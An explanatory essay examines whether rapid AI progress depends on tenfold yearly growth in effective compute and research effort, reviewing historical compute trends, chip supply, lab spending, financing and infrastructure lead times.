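# Does Fast AI Progress Need Research Effort to Grow Tenfold a Year?

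## What would tenfold yearly growth in AI research effort mean?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have put fast-growing resources into them for more than a decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, lists three inputs behind progress in the most advanced AI: computing power, better algorithms and data. Forecasters who expect AI to keep improving quickly usually extrapolate the first two, and several of them calculate that the combined inputs to the leading AI models grow about tenfold every year.

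If fast AI progress depends on research effort growing tenfold a year, a shortage of chips, electricity or money could slow it sharply. By "tenfold a year", forecasters don't mean growth in the stock of chips or in the amount of research that people and AI systems carry out, though readers may take it for either.

### The inputs of a single laboratory

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips do. It can be counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, or by the capacity for such work, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest known AI data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard on the field's growth from the research institute Epoch AI.

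A much smaller, hypothetical laboratory rents 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year and employs 1,000 researchers. It uses about a quarter of its chips for *inference*, or running finished models for customers. It trains its next flagship model on 30,000 chips for 90 days. If those chips run at 35% of their peak speed, the training run takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. This is the laboratory's *training compute*, and it uses only 7% of the year's capacity. Most of the remaining two-thirds is *experiment compute*, which researchers use to try out ideas at small scale, test which ones still work at larger scale, and train models that the laboratory never releases.

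These proportions follow outside estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference that year and $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute, of which only around $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. The estimates rely on investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Firmer data came later from two Chinese companies that went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs in R&D compute spending at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. The final runs' share of the FLOP actually performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips that run experiments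 sit idle more often than chips on a final run.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, seems to divide its compute in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, though the filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

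Now suppose the laboratory's researchers find a training method that reproduces last year's model with a third of the FLOP. The *algorithmic efficiency* of training has then tripled. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance, relative to a base year. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*, the compute the laboratory would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

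### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The most explicit derivation of the tenfold figure is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report multiplies three yearly growth factors from the past decade: about 1.5 for compute per dollar, due to better hardware; about 2.5 for investment in computing hardware; and about 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 as a conservative estimate.

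In its second year, the imaginary laboratory spends 2.5 times as much on chips, and each dollar rents 1.5 times as much capacity. Its physical compute therefore grows 3.75-fold, from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 375,000. Its new methods also make each FLOP three times as effective, so it can do what would have taken 1,125,000 H100-equivalents with the first year's methods. Its effective compute has thus grown 11.25-fold. The calculation doesn't include staff, who may still number 1,000.

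In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reach the figure slightly differently. They start from the compute used in notable frontier training runs, which has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. That factor already includes increased spending and hardware improvements, so they multiply it only by a threefold gain from better training algorithms. The result is 13.5, which they describe as "over 10x per year".

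A third use of the tenfold figure is to measure AI progress in years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from Forethought, count each order of magnitude (factor of ten) of effective compute as one year of AI progress at the recent pace. They estimate that AI software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, which they count as 6 to 16 years' worth of progress.

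The agreement among these three is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on much the same measurements. All three rely on Epoch AI's compute data, and both the DeepMind report and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, by Ho and colleagues. These inputs are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives yearly growth of about 5x for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models and roughly 2–6x for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to between 10x and 30x. Genewein and colleagues themselves place tenfold at the lower end of published estimates.

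The estimates differ partly because forecasters count different improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse exclude from their tenfold figure everything developers do to a model after its main training phase, such as teaching it to use tools or to reason at length before it answers. Anthropic informally estimates that this work adds another factor of three a year, which would bring the total above 30x. In another Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden count these techniques as part of software progress and still use a total of about 10x.

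Growth in effective training compute was uneven from year to year, so tenfold a year is a fair summary of a decade but a poor guide to the growth between any two models. OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-4 about four years apart, and raw training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better training algorithms contributed a further 5- to 50-fold gain, and that effective training compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. Growth of exactly tenfold a year would have produced a 10,000-fold increase over those four years.

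Effective and physical compute can also grow at different rates during inference, when laboratories run models they have already trained. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw chip capacity grew 2.6-fold, so counting only chips would have understated the growth by a factor of almost 1.8.

### The arithmetic of growth rates

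Growth factors multiply, which makes them awkward to compare, so most of the literature uses their logarithms, which add. In base ten, the three DeepMind factors become 0.18 for hardware, 0.40 for spending and 0.48 for algorithms. Before rounding, they add up to 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, or 11.25x.

In this form, spending accounts for 38% of the growth in effective compute, hardware for 17% and algorithms for 45%. Spending and hardware together make up physical compute, which therefore supplies 55% of the growth, close to the even split between compute and software that Davidson and Houlden assume. If spending on chips stopped growing while the other two factors carried on, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, which in this form is 62% of the former rate. This assumes that the factors are independent. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption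 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arguing that many algorithmic gains grow with the scale of compute.

A yearly growth factor also gives a doubling time, which in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly factor). For the 5x growth in training compute, this is 12 × 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 5.2 months, the same figure that Epoch AI gives on its dashboard. The table below lists doubling times for a range of yearly factors and compares each factor with tenfold growth.

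| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Share of the tenfold growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 100% |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 70% |
| 3.2x | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 50% |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 40% |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 30% |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 20 months | 18% |
| 1x (no growth) | 0 | none | 0% |

As the last column shows, a fall from 10x to 5x a year reduces the growth rate by only 30%. To halve the rate, growth would have to fall to 3.2x a year, the square root of ten, because two years at 3.2x produce the same growth as one year at 10x. Even doubling every year is 30% of the tenfold rate.

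Whether the loss is small depends on how it is measured. After ten years, a quantity that grows tenfold a year has multiplied by ten billion. One that grows fivefold has multiplied by about ten million, so it is a thousand times smaller. Yet it is only three years behind, because the faster quantity reached that level after seven years. If each further tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by the same amount, the delay is the right measure of the loss, and the logarithmic rate measures how fast AI progresses. If improvement is proportional to effective compute itself, the thousandfold gap is the right measure. Genewein and colleagues leave open which of these holds, or whether the truth lies somewhere in between.

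The same logarithms let researchers work backwards from results to inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. Their formula reads:

growth of time horizon = sensitivity × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

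All three growth terms are logarithmic rates, and the sensitivity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. The paper takes the growth of the horizon and of compute from data, estimates the sensitivity, and solves for the remaining growth term. The result is 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 3.5, which is near the threefold gain in the tenfold calculation. The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9x to 37x a year, so the data leave the figure very uncertain.

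### From effective compute to research effort

*Research effort* is the total input to research in a given year. If people did all the research, we could measure it simply by counting them, perhaps adjusting for skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's supply of researchers grows by no more than 4% a year, which is far short of tenfold.

Research effort is harder to count now that AI systems do some of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the AI contribution in researcher-equivalents, the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute as much. Suppose AI systems in the imaginary laboratory do the work of 100 researchers, and this contribution grows tenfold every year while the human staff stays at 1,000. Total research effort goes from 1,100 to 2,000 in the first year, a factor of 1.8. In the second year it reaches 11,000, a factor of 5.5, and in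 the third 101,000, a factor of 9.2. The total grows much more slowly than the AI contribution while people do most of the research, and approaches tenfold growth only once AI systems do most of it.

This sum treats AI systems and people as interchangeable, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He points out that if all research labour were homogeneous, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. In his model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, and AI can perform only some of them. More copies of the same AI speed up those tasks, but the tasks left to humans then limit the overall pace of research. His "effective compute" also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, multiplied by how much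 research each unit of compute yields, and is measured in researcher-equivalents, so his figures are not comparable with the tenfold growth in DeepMind's report.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden therefore model research input as labour to the power α multiplied by experiment compute to the power 1 − α, with a middle value of 0.5 for α. At that value, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute gives √10, or about 3.2, times the research input. Research input grows tenfold only if both labour and experiment compute do. A claim that research effort grew tenfold can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the speaker counts experiment compute as part of effort.

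### Two meanings of fast progress

Forecasters also differ in what they mean by fast progress. It can mean that AI models keep improving at their recent pace. Researchers track this with measures such as METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A much more ambitious meaning is that AI drives a *century in a decade*, with as much technological progress in ten years as in the past hundred, including in medicine, materials and energy as well as AI itself.

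Language models might keep improving at today's rate for years without the world making a century's worth of progress in a decade, because drug trials and factory construction might take as long as ever. If AI systems became good enough to do most research, the world might also make that much progress even while the models improved more slowly than they do now.

For the first of these two outcomes, tenfold growth is simply what accompanied the recent pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden use past experience to equate one order of magnitude of effective compute with one year of progress, so progress at the past rate "requires" tenfold growth by definition. The equation holds for the future only if a given increase in effective compute keeps producing the same improvement. There is reason for caution, because growth in training compute alone did not determine the pace of improvement in the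 past. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, but the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

Nobody has observed a century of technological progress in a decade, so any estimate of the research growth it requires has to come from a model of how research turns into technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model and conclude that total research effort would have to rise by a factor of 600 or more over the ten years. That is about one doubling a year, or 28% of the tenfold rate on a logarithmic scale, so the requirement stays well below tenfold even if the model is off by a good margin. But the 600 refers to all research effort, by people and AI systems together,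 in every field of technology. As long as AI systems do only a small part of the world's research, a laboratory can multiply its effective compute tenfold year after year while that total barely changes.

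## How fast has AI compute grown in the past?

Physical compute once grew tenfold a year, even without counting gains from better algorithms. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis that later papers usually call *AI and Compute*, compared the training compute of well-known systems between 2012 and 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier at the start of the period, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program near its end. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year.

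OpenAI's researchers counted the arithmetic operations directly where a paper described the model in enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. Both methods give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, which its developers trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Over a 300,000-fold rise, a threefold error at one end would only move the doubling time to 3.1 or 3.7 months.

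Before the 2010s, growth was far slower. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied 123 milestone systems released since 1952 and found that training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2024, Epoch AI updated the work with three times as many compute estimates. The table gives the main results. Most of the estimates were given as either a yearly growth factor or a doubling time, and the other figure is calculated from it.

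| Period | Models counted | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | 1.5x | 21 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 1959–2012 | Well-known early systems | 1.4x | about 24 months | OpenAI |
| 2012–2017 | Well-known systems with high compute for their time | 11.5x | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| 2010–2024 | Notable models | 4.1x | 5.9 months | Epoch AI |
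| 2010–2024 | Frontier models (ten largest at release) | 5.3x | 5.0 months | Epoch AI |
| 2018–2024 | Frontier models | 4.2x | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
| 2017–2024 | Notable language models | 9.5x | 3.7 months | Epoch AI |
| 2020–2026 | Frontier language models | 5x | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the later estimates of five to six months comes from the choice of period. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, even though they had 31 models and OpenAI had 15. Over the longer period from 2012 to early 2022, the same method gave 5.7 months.

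AlphaGo Zero accounts for much of the difference between estimates of compute growth. It used so much compute for its time that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much, according to a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. A trend line is therefore very steep if it ends at AlphaGo Zero and almost flat if it starts there. Lyzhov looked at 2018 to 2020, found a doubling time of more than two years, and argued that growth had stalled.

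Sevilla and colleagues explained the conflict by splitting the models into two groups. They said that in late 2015 a few large companies began to train flagship systems with 10 to 100 times the compute of other milestone models. Compute for ordinary milestone models kept doubling every five to six months, while compute for the flagships doubled about every ten months. OpenAI's trend line started among the ordinary models and ended among the flagships, so it was steeper than the trend for either group. The split is open to question because the researchers picked out the flagships by eye before choosing a statistical threshold, and they said that other readings were possible.

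By 2024 Epoch AI was using a simpler definition, which counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Frontier compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend with a break around 2018 fits the data better, with growth of 4.2x a year after the break (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x). This calculation leaves out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers growth after the break to 3.3x a year and lengthens the doubling time from six months to seven.

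The reason growth slowed is less clear. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers available at the time, so researchers could scale them up by using more chips. OpenAI's description of the period fits this: most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large-scale results from the next two years used 10 to 100. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues suggest other possible explanations, including the chip shortage that began in 2020 and large models that companies never disclosed.

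Language models caught up in the same way a few years later. Their training compute grew 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, almost as fast as OpenAI's old rate, but they started far below the largest systems in other fields. Once they reached the frontier around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to 5x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year, a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold.

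GPT-4's estimated training compute is consistent with growth of 4x to 5x a year. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4x to 5x a year from that point leads to between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate OpenAI found in 2018, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 times the estimate for GPT-4.

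### Training runs, chip sales and installed chips

All these rates describe the compute of a single, final training run, because the data leave out the experiments that came before it. A developer can enlarge that run by buying more or better chips, running them longer, or moving chips from other work. The largest training runs can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for several years.

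The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find the evidence statistically significant. The slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet entered the company's reported sales by July 2026. Quarterly growth is also noisy. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be 16x a year if it continued.

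The installed stock is the chips still in use from all past sales. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and by the end of that year chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of these chips were running yet, and if a chip takes one or two quarters to put into operation, the working stock was 12 to 16 million.

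While the stock of AI chips is young, it can grow faster than sales. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Epoch AI estimates that this was 2.7 times what they added in 2024, so the 2024 additions must have been about 5 million, which leaves less than 2 million at the end of 2023. The stock therefore almost quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will settle towards 2.5x as well. The most recent figure, 2.6x in a year, is already close to that. Epoch AI also found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3x a year from 2019.

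OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's. The data centres it rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Allowing for that, Epoch AI converts the three figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of about 4x a year.

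The 4x figure is an estimate. Because 0.2 GW is rounded, power could have grown anywhere from 2.7x to 3.6x a year, and the conversion from power to compute depends on which chips OpenAI used when. A separate calculation from the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar total for that year. Neither estimate includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add another 25%.

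The record for the most compute at a single AI data centre has grown a little more slowly than OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. In September 2024 the Colossus 1 site in Memphis held the record, with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Performance per dollar has grown the slowest of these quantities. Epoch AI divides the peak computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted spending on them, and finds growth of 1.49x a year since 2023 (90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x). Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One of those chips, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so it provides 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also growth of about 1.5x a year over nine years.

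Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 3.5x a year. Multiplying this by 1.49 for better chips gives 5.2x, close to the observed 5x annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplied about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing the rest. This split is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same years.

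### The 2022 warning that growth could not last

Less than two months after OpenAI's analysis appeared, Carey (2018) argued in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022) made a fuller version of the argument in *AI and Compute*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They extended OpenAI's trend line and calculated its cost at Google's cloud computing prices, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

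At that price, a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the gross domestic product of the United States. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP only eleven months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of passing data between thousands of processors during training. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might already have broken.

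They were right about the trend line itself. Staying on it would have required a model trained with about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021. But Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, and Google released it two years later. By the end of 2025, the trend would have required a model trained with roughly 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training it would have taken all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then about seven years, running at 35% of their peak speed.

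If anything, the warning came after the slowdown had begun. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by their own numbers GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend. Epoch AI later dated the start of the slowdown to around 2018.

Their wider conclusion has proved less accurate. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger training runs, though they thought growth in compute would slow rather than stop abruptly. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described demand for the largest models as apparently slowing. But developers kept increasing their training compute four- to fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 34% to 43% below OpenAI's rate, but still enough for a 10,000-fold increase in about six to seven years.

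Budgets also grew beyond what Lohn and Musser thought likely. They called it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as physicists had spent on finding the Higgs boson. No public estimate puts one training run that high, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The 2026 commitment is almost four times the cost of the Higgs search, though it also covers experiments and customer use. Since 2023, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, slightly faster than in Lohn and Musser's most favourable case.

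### How little is known since early 2025

The figure of 5x a year for frontier language models is less certain after early 2025. Many of the largest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the models and most details of their training private, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on such models after that date. The 5x trend "since 2020" is therefore based mainly on its first five years, and might not yet show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

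Growth over short periods is hard to estimate, even with better data. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4x a year over the 27 months up to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That range includes both a sharp slowdown and a return to the rate OpenAI reported earlier.

Estimates of developers' total computing capacity provide an indirect check on how fast training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute, owned or rented, that five leading developers use. Its estimates are less certain for Google and Meta, because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of their business. The estimates for OpenAI are firmer, and they show its capacity growing about 4x a year to the end of 2025. OpenAI's training runs could have grown 5x a year only if they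 ran longer or used a larger share of its chips. If they didn't run longer, that share would have had to rise by a quarter every year. This was possible for a time, because final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The public evidence is therefore consistent with training runs growing either 4x or 5x a year.

### Has any physical measure sustained tenfold growth?

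The training compute of record-setting AI systems has grown more than tenfold a year only once, from 2012 to 2017, starting with a system trained on two graphics cards. The training compute of language models grew almost that fast on average between 2017 and 2024, but only because they were catching up with the largest AI systems until 2020. In 2025 the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). To repeat the 50,000-fold increase from two chips to 100,000, a developer would need 5 billion chips, about 250 times the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

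Chip sales, the installed stock of chips and OpenAI's capacity each grew less than tenfold in every year for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. The fastest growth was 6x, in chip sales in 2023, and it lasted one year. On a logarithmic scale, the latest growth rates are 70% of the tenfold rate for training compute, 60% for OpenAI's capacity, about 40% for the world's stock and sales of chips, and 17% for performance per dollar.

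Forecasters who count on tenfold annual growth in effective compute don't need physical compute to grow faster than it has recently. The Google DeepMind calculation assumes that physical compute grows 3.75x a year, slightly less than OpenAI managed in 2024 and 2025. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, AI models can keep improving at their recent pace as long as physical compute grows about fourfold a year. The world's stock of chips is already growing more slowly than that, so the leading developers can only keep up fourfold growth by taking a larger share of that stock each year.

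## How long can compute keep growing at recent rates?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still have room to increase their share for some years.

The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimates for that month, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These total 6.1 million, out of 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. Some of the rest went to smaller AI developers and to systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

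### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI illustrates how long this can last with a simple calculation. Suppose two firms hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

A single developer's share of compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the leading four or five developers all grow this fast, their combined share reaches 100% sooner because it starts higher.

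The world's stock of compute has grown more slowly than the illustration assumes. If it keeps growing at the latest rate of 2.6x a year, two firms whose compute grows 4x a year would double their share in 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three years, which is early 2029 if we count from the end of 2025.

Taking a larger share also gets more expensive, since long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. By May 2026, when Epoch AI made its calculation, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Five large cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and two of them, Google and Meta, have their own AI laboratories to supply.

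A lab's research compute can grow more slowly than its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after using roughly three-quarters of it for R&D in 2024. If its chips were split in the same proportions as its spending, OpenAI's R&D compute grew about 2.7x while its total grew 4x. Customers may take a larger share in future. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing roughly tenfold a year, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in supply at only 3–4x.

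### Paying for more chips

Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can't grow faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that 4x growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That starting point is already almost 1% of the world's yearly output. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year (4 ÷ 1.49), reaching about $19 trillion in 2030. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

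Actual spending is growing fast, but much more slowly than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Epoch AI, using a slightly different count, projects $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for 2027, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which is about 50% more than Epoch AI's figure for 2026.

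The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current income. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were about $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after it published its results. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027.

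So far, lenders have been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the funding of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly the full amount. About $34.5 billion goes to a separate company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. A further $15.2 billion, partially guaranteed by Google, pays for five data centres.

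Epoch AI infers that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2027, but there is little evidence for later years. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW of chips in the same way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to $700 billion. The guarantors also earn their money from AI chips, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

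The labs are planning for more growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic has also promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, Finance.ua reports.

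### Longer waits for larger projects

Turning money into working chips also takes time. Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argue that this delay grows with the size of the investment and will slow the growth of compute. They call the delay lead time and measure it from planning a project to deploying the AI model built with it. The table gives their estimates.

| A laboratory's compute investment | What it has to do | Lead time |
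|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | about 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Significantly upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new, cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho argue that because nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, investors prefer to expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time. After each step, investors wait for the new models to reach customers and then decide whether to continue. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, so the decisions come further apart.

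In 2025 OpenAI used more than $15 billion worth of compute, and Edelman and Ho estimated that this stock was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the lengthening delays, they expect a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035. The stock's value would then grow by an average of about 1.5x a year. Because each dollar also buys more computing over time, physical compute would still grow by more than 2x a year.

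Edelman and Ho admit that the delay could be much smaller, perhaps four months for each tenfold increase. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take up to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. The argument is also about a laboratory's total compute, and Edelman and Ho thought that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if laboratories used a larger share of their chips for training.

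Events since then count against the first half of the argument, that investors will wait for results. OpenAI's compute spending is set to triple in 2026, faster than the 2.2x annual growth that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. Anthropic's lenders committed much of their money before its revenue took off. A two-year building time doesn't slow growth if a company orders the next data centre while the last one is being built.

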